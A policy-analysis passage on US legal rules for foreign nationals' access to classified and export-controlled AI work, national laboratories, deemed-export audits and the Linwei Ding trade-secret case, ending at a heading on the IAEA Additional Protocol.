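The United States may share Restricted Data with another country only under an agreement for cooperation. The two governments must sign it, officials must make the findings the Atomic Energy Act requires, and both sides must settle the security arrangements. A company can't use an export license, a visit approval or a Limited Access Authorization in place of the agreement. The same restrictions on foreign release apply to Formerly Restricted Data, despite its name.

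NATO has received some American nuclear information under an agreement of June 1964. But an agency head could not simply make an exception to show a foreign observer one nuclear test result, as she might for an ordinary Secret document.

Restricted Data also lacks the EAR's simple exclusion for published information. People with access to it must send anything that might contain it to a specially trained reviewer, even if they worked it out from open literature. This is particularly awkward when testing language models, which are good at combining scattered public facts. A cleared tester who gets a plausible weapon design from a model can't decide for herself that it is harmless because every fact in it was on the internet. Restricted Data also doesn't lose its classification after a fixed number of years.

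### Classified work at AI developers

These rules affect only a small part of what AI developers do, mainly government deployments and tests that use classified information. A model does not become classified because an intelligence agency uses it, but the agency's documents and prompts and the model's answers may be classified. Foreign employees can therefore train a model but are not allowed to observe its classified use. If the model fails on a classified network, the person best able to explain the failure may be unable to examine it. A version trained further on classified documents would probably be classified, since its output might reveal their contents.

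Companies have announced some of this work. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that national security agencies were using Claude Gov, a special set of its models, in classified settings. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory where the Energy Department has its own rules for foreign visitors. Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of that department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could receive, so they could build a filter themselves. The partnerships that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may have added to this work.

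Far more would change if the government classified training itself. The ordinary classification order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, so the government can't classify a company's research simply by declaring it important. A large government contract for training frontier models could meet that condition.

Everyone who worked on such a contract would need a clearance. The Indian engineer and a colleague with a green card would each need a Limited Access Authorization, and the company would have to show for each of them that no suitable American was readily available. If the government classified the work as Top Secret, neither could be authorized and both would have to leave the project. American staff without clearances might wait more than six months, unless they received temporary access.

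The company could not store the classified weights or code at its own office in London, because contractors' employees may keep classified material abroad only at places under US government control. It would also need government approval before publishing even unclassified information about the contract. If it published fewer papers as a result, more of its methods would remain subject to the EAR.

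A foreign observer could still visit a cleared site, but only on a classified assignment under a contract or an agreement between governments. US officials would decide what she saw of the model training, and the company could not tell her what they had withheld.

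## How do US national laboratories admit foreign nationals?

If the US government trained frontier models itself, it might well do so at one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which already run supercomputers and do both open and secret research. In fiscal 2023 these laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to Senate Intelligence Committee figures quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). A foreign researcher doing unclassified work needs approval and often a background check, but no clearance. At the three nuclear weapons laboratories, a statute generally closes weapons-related areas to citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

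### Who needs approval

US national laboratories admit foreign nationals under the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that replaced a 2021 version on March 31. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the department writes the order into their contracts. The contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, included the order by April 2.

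The order covers more people than the deemed-export rule. Nearly everyone without US citizenship needs approval, including green card holders and people who only log in remotely. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* applies the order to the lab's foreign employees as well as its guests if they work on sensitive topics.

The order also defines nationality more broadly than BIS does. The department counts a person as a national of a country if she was born there, holds its citizenship, or works for or represents an organization based there. If she has ties to several countries, the strictest rule for any of them governs her request. A national laboratory would therefore treat a Canadian engineer born in Shanghai as Chinese, and also a British scientist employed by a university in Beijing.

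How much checking a person faces depends on which of the department's lists her country is on. The sensitive countries list is the broadest, and stricter rules apply to "countries of risk" and state sponsors of terrorism. In a December 2025 notice to its staff, Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, listed the countries in those two stricter groups as Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

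### From request to arrival

Suppose a British researcher and a Chinese researcher each want to spend a year at Berkeley Lab, testing an AI model on unclassified chemistry data. Each request must list the information and areas the researcher would have access to, the reason, the dates, and the Energy Department program whose mission the work would advance. A foreign observer would have trouble naming a program, since reporting to another government does not advance one unless the United States has agreed to make that reporting part of it.

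The British researcher submits a résumé covering every job since she turned 18. Her Chinese colleague fills in a longer questionnaire, where he lists his co-authors, the journals he has reviewed for, and any money he has received from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years. He also reports any service in such a country's military or intelligence agencies and any close relatives who work for its government.

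The main background check is an "indices check", in which the department asks other US agencies whether they already hold information on the person. This is much less thorough than a clearance investigation. It can catch someone the FBI already suspects, but it will probably miss a person who has never come to an agency's attention. The result is valid for two years.

| Person's ties | Indices check | Longest single approval | Other requirements |
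|---|---|---|---|
| Country on none of the lists | Only for sensitive subjects or more secure areas | Four years, or two for those subjects and areas | Résumé for researchers |
| Other sensitive country | Before access, except for some research at shared facilities | Two years | Résumé for researchers |
| Country of risk | Before access | Two years | Questionnaire; senior approval for restricted research |
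| State sponsor of terrorism | Before access | Two years | Questionnaire; approval by the Energy Secretary or a top deputy, unless the person has a green card |

The department recommends filing a request 45 days before the start date if the check must be finished by then, which is still shorter than the average wait for an export license. At Jefferson Lab, the vetting period is seven days for most foreigners outside the groups subject to the strictest rules, and it used to be seven days for those groups too. In exceptional cases, a counterintelligence officer's advice can replace the check, but not for someone who is taking a job.

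"Sensitive subjects" include all export-controlled technology and some kinds of protected but unclassified information. One kind covers weaknesses in information systems, and an AI model good at finding software flaws would produce a lot of this information. Approval under the order does not replace an export license, so the laboratory must also check whether the visitor needs one.

The department uses its Science and Technology Risk Matrix to restrict work on some emerging technologies that neither classification nor export controls protect. If the Chinese researcher wants to work in a restricted area, the department's local office must first agree to consider his request. The laboratory then has to explain how his access would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff vet him more deeply, and an under secretary or a designee decides. If the department restricted frontier model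 training in the matrix, it could keep most Chinese researchers out of that work at its laboratories without waiting for BIS to put model weights back on the Commerce Control List.

### Hosts and escorts

Each laboratory has a site security plan that states who approves visits, when foreign visitors need an escort and how many one host may supervise. Only a US citizen can approve a request. The host is an employee who is responsible for the visitor's conduct and must know enough about the work to understand what the visitor is doing. This requirement is sensible for AI research, because a guard could watch someone copy a training method without realizing what was happening.

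Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism may not host any foreign national, and nationals of countries of risk may not host people from sensitive countries. A foreign national from any listed country also needs a waiver to directly supervise a cleared contractor employee. The waiver requirement could split up an AI team whose best-qualified leader is a Chinese national, even if she never sees anything classified.

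If the laboratory learns something new and relevant about a visitor, it has 30 days to decide whether she may stay. It can suspend her access and take another 45 days to reach a final decision.

The order is more flexible when governments have made an agreement. Researchers from countries that have formally joined a project such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory do not need a separate request to receive the information the partners have agreed to share. An under secretary can also approve whole categories of restricted access at once, including visits under agreements between governments. The order does not apply to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under its safeguards agreement with the United States. An observer program based on an agreement between governments could use similar arrangements, but a single laboratory could not create them for its guests.

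Classified visits have had separate rules. The Department of Energy's *Classified Visits Involving Foreign Nationals* (2004) allowed foreign nationals to see classified information only under an international agreement or treaty.

### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from parts of these laboratories, from weapons factories and from sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion. The ban took effect on April 15, 2025. In December 2025, Congress moved it from Title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6222 of Title 10, where its heading is *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

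The Energy Secretary, acting through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, can waive the ban for one person. At least 30 days before admitting that person, the Secretary must certify to Congress that:

- the visit is in the national security interests of the United States
- the visitor will see no classified information or Restricted Data
- the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks
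- the background check found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries

The last finding covers only unreported ties, so the Secretary could still admit a Chinese arms control officer who openly declares a military career, but not a physicist who conceals a year of work for an army institute. The second finding is a bigger obstacle for an observer, because it rules out a waiver for anyone sent to look at classified AI work.

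The statute covers only facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration. According to the American Institute of Physics, an explanation accompanying the law allows officials to partition mixed-use sites, such as the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Livermore. A Chinese scientist could in principle work in the part used for basic research.

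The ban also exempts green card holders, people involved in IAEA inspections, and people who exchange information in support of US nonproliferation work under a treaty or another binding agreement. An agreement on AI observers might fit this last exception if it dealt with models that help people build nuclear weapons. An agreement about the general pace of AI development would be much harder to fit.

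The department's order is stricter than the statute on who may enter and looser on waivers. It bars citizens of the four countries from "any facility" of the three laboratories, apart from public areas, and lists no exception for green card holders, so a laboratory that follows its wording may turn away people whom Congress left it free to admit. For a waiver, the order requires only a finding that the visit is in the national security interest, but an order can't relax a statute, so the Secretary still needs all four findings.

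The law also requires a background check on people from every other country on the sensitive list before they enter these facilities. Congress recommends completing the checks in 15 days, while the department advises laboratories to allow 45.

### The campaign against Chinese researchers

Some senators want to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories. On June 23, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright about Chinese nationals at the laboratories. Their letter, which Lee published in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), gives department figures for fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times.

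The last figure, 5,000, includes remote use, so a chemist in Shanghai who sent instructions to an instrument in Illinois could be counted without having left China. The figures for visits and assignments add up to about 3,200, the same as the number of Chinese nationals the laboratories approved in fiscal 2024, excluding green card holders. If the two counts cover the same kinds of access, the numbers hardly changed after Congress passed the ban at the weapons laboratories. This would not be surprising, because the ban does not cover most of the 17 laboratories.

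In January, Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators had argued that vetting was not enough, in a letter included in Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). They said that the department's counterintelligence office can't keep up with the number of Chinese applicants, that China hides researchers' links to the Communist Party, and that the Chinese government can force even an innocent scientist to hand over what he has learned.

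The point about coercion is the hardest to answer, since no background check can reveal what a government will demand next year. But the same risk applies equally to a Chinese green card holder with parents in Nanjing, whom the senators' bill would not restrict. A shortage of vetting staff is a reason to hire more or approve fewer visits, but does not by itself justify a complete ban. The senators cited no specific theft in either letter.

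The department's order briefly gives the official case for foreign researchers, which is that much of the laboratories' unclassified work takes place "in collaboration with the international community". The 2,100 Chinese employees are also evidence that the laboratories want foreign staff, since without them the laboratories would have to hire other people or leave the work undone. According to the Arms Control Association, an earlier moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries disrupted normal contact between American scientists and their foreign colleagues and harmed cooperation between laboratories, even though officials approved a limited number of waivers.

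### The GATE Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in March 2025 that would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all national laboratories. The U.S. Congress' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would bar access to the laboratories' information and technology as well as their buildings, so a Chinese scientist could not get around the ban by working remotely. It would also end access for people who already have approval. Green card holders would be exempt.

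The Energy Secretary could waive the ban for one person after consulting the department's intelligence director and a senior FBI official. The Secretary would have to certify that the benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks, and notify six congressional committees within 30 days of granting the waiver. Such a waiver would be easier to grant than one at the weapons laboratories, where the Secretary must certify the findings to Congress a month in advance.

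The bill has not become law. Senator Mike Lee said in June 2026 that Democrats were blocking it in the Senate energy committee, which he chairs. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on August 13, and AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors or further action for it. The original Senate sponsors were all Republicans, although the Washington Free Beacon predicted broad bipartisan support. Congress had earlier left a similar proposal, Senator Marco Rubio's ban at every laboratory, out of the fiscal 2025 act.

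### AI work under the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has made access to the laboratories more urgent for AI developers. President Trump started it in November 2025 to build a shared platform where researchers can train scientific AI models with federal data and the laboratories' supercomputers. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Secretary to establish "the highest standards of vetting" for users and collaborators, and to make outside partners comply with classification and export-control requirements, but it sets no nationality rule. It also directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries.

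The detailed rules came after the order. In March 2026, a group of experts was still working on the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, according to a Department of Energy presentation (2026). The department demonstrated the platform on July 22, when it expected to give access to about 278 teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). A department fact sheet describes a system for open, restricted and classified work, so foreign researchers could probably use only some parts of the platform.

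Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion in October 2026 to a consortium that supports the Genesis Mission. If one of these companies asks its Indian engineer to help a laboratory adapt a model, she may need the laboratory's approval even if she works from California and already has an export license for the technology. A colleague with a green card may also need the laboratory's approval, even though he could see the same files at the company without a license.

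### Would the new high-security computing sites admit foreigners?

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security contains no rule on foreign staff or visitors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of high-security computing facilities, but in it Trump asks officials for a roadmap within 90 days. The roadmap "should include" such facilities if Congress provides the money.

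Under existing rules, who could enter a site would therefore depend on where the government builds it and what it does there. At an open laboratory such as Berkeley, foreign researchers could work on an unclassified system after the usual checks. If the same system directly supported the National Nuclear Security Administration at Los Alamos, the statute would keep out Chinese citizens without green cards unless the Secretary granted a waiver. Classified work at a company's own data center would come under the industrial security rules, which exclude nearly all foreign staff.

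The sites will probably admit few foreigners in practice. The memorandum is meant to give military and intelligence agencies more computing power, and much of their work is classified. A foreign observer would have a much better chance of being admitted to an unclassified Genesis project, but that project might reveal little about the most advanced government models.

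## Do the rules stop leaks, and what do they cost in staff?

Nobody knows how many leaks the deemed export rule prevents. Auditors who examined it between 2002 and 2011 found that the Commerce Department could not tell how many companies were failing to apply for licenses, and did little to check whether license holders followed the terms. In the best-documented theft of AI technology, a Google engineer misused access that came with his job, and a license requirement would probably not have stopped him. The rule's effect on staffing is also hard to measure. But most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so a broad restriction on foreign employees could deprive developers of many researchers.

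### Missing applications and unchecked licenses

In 2000, Commerce's inspector general concluded that companies seemed lax about the rule, because they were seeking licenses for far fewer foreign workers than could enter the country on specialty work visas. GAO followed up in *Export Controls* (2002). Its auditors analyzed Commerce's license records for fiscal 2001, compared the visa data Commerce used to look for violators with immigration records it did not use, and interviewed officials and companies.

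Commerce approved 822 deemed-export applications that year and rejected three. Chinese nationals accounted for 73% of the approvals, mostly for work on electronics. Commerce also screened tens of thousands of visa applications from people abroad to find employers who should have applied but had not. It sent 160 possible cases to its field offices but had no system for tracking the outcomes.

Commerce also overlooked people who were already in the country. About 15,000 people from "countries of concern", which then included China, India and Israel, changed their immigration status that year to take jobs that could have involved controlled technology, and Commerce did not screen their applications. A Chinese student who finished a doctorate in Texas and joined a chip company would have been in this group.

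Commerce rejected so few applications that it relied on license conditions to keep foreign employees away from anything they weren't allowed to see. Pentagon officials told GAO that the conditions were critical to their accepting many applications. Yet the auditors found no evidence that Commerce visited companies to check whether the conditions were being followed. Senior Commerce officials said their staff lacked the expertise to judge whether a foreign engineer had helped design a chip above the permitted performance, and could not monitor her conversations with colleagues. The second problem is more serious, because the rule is largely about know-how that people pick up from colleagues, which is much harder to inspect than physical security.

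Two years later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) again criticized the lack of inspections. It also found that BIS had approved 78 of 107 applications for nationals of Iran and Iraq in fiscal 2000 to 2003, despite a general policy of denying exports to those countries. BIS relied on a 1997 legal opinion that the bans on exports to Iran and Iraq did not apply to their citizens. The inspector general objected that the EAR treat a release to an Iranian as an export to Iran. That is the more natural reading of the text, though BIS's approach at least let officials consider the individual as well as their nationality.

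The inspector general also thought the rule had too many gaps, including the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, the exemption for green card holders, and the practice of counting only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. The inspector general wanted BIS to require a license whenever the technology was controlled for the person's country of birth, but BIS kept its latest-status test.

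Even Commerce's scientists had trouble following the rule. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology had a controlled machine tool at a Maryland laboratory with about 45 foreign guest researchers. Such tools can help make missile parts and centrifuges for enriching uranium. The inspector general could not establish which guests had access to the machine or its manual.

Part of the confusion was over the word "and" in the EAR's definition of "use", which covered operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling "and" refurbishing equipment. Some BIS officials held that technology was controlled as "use" technology only if it covered all six activities, while the inspector general thought any one should be enough. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), the uncertainty made extra work for the National Institutes of Health, which followed Commerce's guidance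 and applied for 37 licenses. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

### The committee that wanted to replace the rule

BIS tried to tighten the rule in 2005. Companies and universities objected that severe limits on foreign experts would damage their research, and BIS withdrew its proposal in June 2006, as FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy* recounts. It then appointed twelve people from business and universities to a Deemed Export Advisory Committee chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin.

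In December 2007, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee concluded that the rule "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and that the government should replace it, as quoted in beSpacific's *Final Report of the Deemed Export Advisory Committee*. The committee argued that information now moved too freely, people traveled too much and other countries had become too capable for the old system to work. Its report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), opens with a remark by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, that people who guard their toothbrushes and diamonds with equal zeal will probably lose fewer toothbrushes and more diamonds. The committee wanted a simpler system with "higher fences" around a few technologies, Physics Today reported.

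According to GAO's later summary of the committee's report, the committee thought that controls on technology inside the country could significantly strengthen national security, but that they also imposed burdens on American companies and universities that overseas competitors did not face.

The committee's proposal for higher fences was never adopted. In February 2008, a letter from twelve business organizations, announced by the trade association NFTC (2008), questioned whether the committee's recommendations were practical. BIS asked for public comments that May, in *Commerce Department Seeks Public Comments on Refining Deemed Export Policy* (2008). The deemed export rule remained in place, and ten years later Congress wrote the rule's central idea into law. The committee's approach resembles the graded vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose for AI developers.

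### A million visas and three thousand licenses

GAO's 2011 audit compared immigration data with Commerce's license records for fiscal 2004 to 2009. In that period, the government approved H-1B visas for about 1.05 million people from 13 countries of concern who worked in engineering, computing, physical sciences or life sciences. Commerce issued deemed-export licenses covering 3,178 people from those countries, or about three for every thousand approved for H-1B visas.

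The small number of licenses could mean that violations were widespread or that few visa holders needed a license. A programmer who writes payroll software needs a visa but no export license, and GAO acknowledged that many H-1B workers were in that position. If 1% of the visa holders had needed licenses, there should have been about 10,500 licenses, more than three times the actual number. If 0.3% had needed them, nearly everyone who should have had a license could have had one.

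GAO recommended that Commerce estimate the size of the gap by taking a sample of visa petitions in fields such as computing and biotechnology and working out, for each one, whether the employer should have applied for a license. Commerce agreed but never did the work, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. The size of the gap is therefore still unknown, although the government has had the records to estimate it.

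Meanwhile, Commerce had almost stopped screening overseas visa applications. It reviewed 54,000 in fiscal 2001 but only 150 in fiscal 2009, when it referred one to a field office. Officials said that following up leads produced better investigations, but gave the auditors no supporting documents. Commerce also started a program to monitor license conditions in fiscal 2006, but dropped it after fiscal 2007 because of competing priorities and a tight budget.

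The audits led to some changes. They helped bring about the export-license certification on the H-1B petition. According to GAO, Commerce also began screening people who change their immigration status and set up another program to monitor license conditions. But it did so without first assessing where the risk was greatest, so it may have been warning and checking the wrong employers.

From fiscal 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined only 14 companies for releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals without permission. The fines totaled about $2.3 million, an average of roughly $164,000 per company, which is a small sum for a large technology company. The largest fine, $560,000, went to a company that had released technical data to one foreign national. Penalties were harsher in some criminal cases, in which Commerce levied fines of $517,000 and barred one company and two individuals from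 exporting for 20 years.

A low number of penalties might mean that the threat of punishment was deterring violations, or that Commerce was missing most of them. Because screening fell to 150 applications a year, the second explanation is hard to dismiss. But enforcement figures are a poor measure of deterrence, because they don't include cases where a manager reads about a 20-year ban and keeps a foreign engineer off a project.

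### The theft of Google's chip designs

The security case for controlling foreign access rests partly on intelligence. In 2005, the head of the office that coordinates US counterintelligence told Congress that some countries use their citizens who work, study or travel in the United States in organized efforts to get controlled technology. She said that people other than known intelligence officers do much of the collecting, and that the government has little idea when someone who comes on legitimate business has another purpose. A classified version of GAO's report identifies the countries that do this most, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, provides much more detail about one case.

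Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run AI work efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to see confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's data centers. In May 2022 he began copying files into the notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. They included details of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, and of the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

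Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of a Beijing start-up emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China. One of its documents said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded files during a trip to China. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office in California so that Ding would seem to be at work. Ding told a Google investigator that he only wanted a record of his work at the company, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

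A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

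The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

The case shows that one employee could take detailed plans of a leading AI computing system out of a company with guards, cameras and network monitoring. It is much weaker evidence of how far such thefts help China. Ding's lawyers pointed out at sentencing that the judge had found he never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). A better-organized thief might have done more with them.

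### Would a license have stopped him?

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft and espionage, not with breaking export rules. If he had a green card, the deemed export rule did not apply to him. If he was on a work visa, Google might have needed a license to show him some of the chip designs, although BIS has exempted some of this technology for Chinese nationals in the United States since October 2022.

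If Google needed a license and had applied for one when it hired Ding, BIS would have studied his record up to 2019, but the emails from the Beijing start-up came three years later. BIS also approves nearly all the applications it decides for Chinese nationals, so Ding would probably have received a license. His access to the files would then have been lawful under the EAR as well as allowed by Google's own rules.

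A license might still have narrowed that access. Ding worked on software for graphics chips, which Google buys from another company, but he also took the designs of Google's own chips. If the license had covered only his software work, Google might have denied him access to those designs. But according to the indictment, Google already limited the stolen categories of information to employees whose duties related to them. Ding had also signed a promise to keep Google's secrets. Under a typical license, he would have signed another and Google would have sent BIS a yearly report on his job and immigration status, but neither would have revealed that he was uploading designs disguised as notes.

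Closer monitoring would have had a better chance of stopping the leak. Google's records contained evidence of the uploads for more than a year before anyone at the company looked for it. Regular checks on outside business interests might also have turned up his two Chinese companies, which supports the continuous vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose for the most sensitive jobs.

A complete ban on Chinese nationals in such jobs would have stopped Ding, but it would also have excluded every honest Chinese engineer and missed other thieves. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a company in Southern California, took more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets about technology for detecting missile launches and protecting fighter planes. The Department of Justice reported that he received 46 months in prison, about four times Ding's sentence. Gong is a citizen of both the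 United States and China, so the deemed export rule did not apply to him. In another case, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

Prosecutions are an unreliable guide to how much leaks out, because they include only people who were caught. They are also more likely to involve copied files, as in Ding's case, because copying leaves records, while passing on know-how in conversation may not. The Ding case therefore shows that a license is a weak defense against the theft of files, but it doesn't show whether licenses stop know-how from reaching unauthorized people.

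### How much AI developers depend on foreign staff

Just Security cites a CSET finding that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which follows the careers of people who publish at top AI conferences. MacroPolo found that 38% of those who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72% now work at American institutions.

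A rule that drove these people away would do serious damage, but the figures overstate how many of them the deemed export rule covers. CSET's 70% includes green card holders and naturalized Americans, who are not foreign persons under the EAR. MacroPolo classifies people by where they studied, not by citizenship. It also counts published work, which a developer's most secret projects may not produce. Company-level figures would be more useful, but they are not public.

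In ordinary times the rule probably does little harm to AI developers, because few of their staff need licenses. Some companies in the US-China Business Council's survey reported harm to their recruiting, but the survey was not limited to AI companies.

An order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic has a much wider effect, because it applies whatever an employee works on. Khawam and Schnabel argue that such policies will push talent abroad. They note that China recruits through programs such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. Their prediction is plausible, since a researcher who may lose access to her own model overnight has good reason to consider other offers. But the workforce figures can't be used to test it, because they cover 2023 and 2024, before the letter.

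The same figures also suggest that developers can cope with a narrow rule. The deemed export rule has been in force since the 1990s, and foreign researchers still came in large enough numbers to make up most of the field's leaders. They evidently thought American salaries, colleagues and computers outweighed the risk of a license delay. The figures offer little reassurance about a broad rule, because those researchers had never faced one when they decided to come.

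To measure the loss properly, researchers would have to compare people affected by a restriction with similar people who weren't, and track where both groups worked and what they produced over several years. They would also need to count people who turned down a job, because American companies' records don't show them as departures. A student in Bangalore, for example, might read about the June letter and accept an offer in London instead.

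Driving researchers out can also cause the leak the government wants to prevent. A Chinese engineer who leaves California for a competitor in Beijing takes her know-how with her, and export law would do little to stop that, though a job in the United States might have kept her there.

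## On what legal basis have foreign inspectors and officials worked inside controlled US sites?

The US government has sometimes wanted foreigners inside controlled sites. It admitted Soviet monitors to a missile plant in Utah in exchange for the right to monitor a Soviet one, and it let partner countries' staff work in the office that runs the F-35 fighter program. Each time, the foreigners entered under a treaty, a regulation or an agreement between governments, never on a company's invitation alone. The Soviet monitors could measure what left the plant but could not see how it was made, while officials from friendly countries have worked much closer to secret technology.

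### License Exception GOV

License Exception GOV in the EAR is a standing permission for governments and international bodies. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* treats nuclear inspectors very differently from chemical inspectors.

The nuclear paragraph lets companies send "commodities or software" to the IAEA in Vienna, to its field offices in Toronto and Tokyo, and to Euratom, the European nuclear agency, in Luxembourg. The agencies must use the items for official safeguards, which check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The paragraph excludes the most sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and some encryption products. It also excludes technology, so a company could ship a radiation detector to Vienna under this paragraph but would need some other authority to explain the detector's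 controlled design to an inspector.

The chemical paragraph does cover technology. It serves the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). It permits the release of controlled technology "relating to a CWC inspection site", including what foreign members of the team learn by looking at equipment or talking to people, in the United States or abroad. Deemed exports normally happen in these same ways. Suppose an Indian chemist on an OPCW team visits a plant in Texas and asks how a controlled reactor resists corrosion. An answer that reveals controlled technology could otherwise require a license for India, but the exception lets the plant manager answer without one if the technology relates to the site.

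The paragraph has several limits:

- The permission applies only if "the confidentiality of business information is strictly protected".
- It does not cover chemical samples that inspectors collect in the United States.
- It covers "600 series" items, which are military items under Commerce's control, only for a group of close partner countries.
- Nationals of countries that BIS lists as supporters of terrorism need its approval to use certain computers upgraded with equipment exported under the exception.

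The paragraph has no general nationality test, which makes sense for an inspectorate that recruits from many states. It also covers the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S." The Indian chemist may therefore apply what she learned in Texas when she inspects a plant in another country, which is realistic because she can't forget how the reactor works.

Two other paragraphs of the exception concern governments. One covers exports that support a US program with a foreign government or international organization. To use it, a company needs a contract with a US agency and written authorization from the agency in charge. The authorization must list the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology. The program's agreement must already be in operation. The paragraph excludes items controlled because of chemical or biological weapons.

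The other paragraph covers items for official use by "cooperating governments", which include Singapore and Taiwan, within their own territory. An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, so the United Nations does not. The paragraph applies much more clearly to a shipment to a ministry in London than to a conversation with a British official in California. It also excludes cybersecurity items.

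License Exception GOV removes only the need for an export license. It does not require a company to admit anyone to its site, and it does not give anyone access to classified information.

### The nuclear regulator's rule on classified matter

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has a rule that can compel a private company to show classified information to an international inspector. *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* applies once the NRC has confirmed in writing that a person represents the IAEA or another international organization and may make visits under an established agreement with the United States. When that person arrives with the right credentials, the company "shall permit" access to relevant National Security Information (information classified by executive order).

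The information must be relevant to the visit. An inspector may see what the NRC's safeguards rules entitle inspectors to see, and someone on another kind of visit may see what they need to verify information the company has reported. If the NRC's authorization allows it, the company may also give inspectors copies of classified documents, marked for release to their organization. The company must keep, for five years, a record of each document it released and the kinds of documents the inspector saw.

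The rule does not allow access to Restricted Data, so the inspector cannot see nuclear weapon designs. It also requires companies to keep classified matter away from people covered by other international agreements unless the agreement specifically provides for access, so a general promise of transparency between two governments would not be enough.

The rule dates from 1997 and was still in the eCFR in July 2026. It is a useful precedent because it involves private companies, international officials and classified information. But it works because an older safeguards agreement defines what the inspectors check.

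### The Additional Protocol with the IAEA

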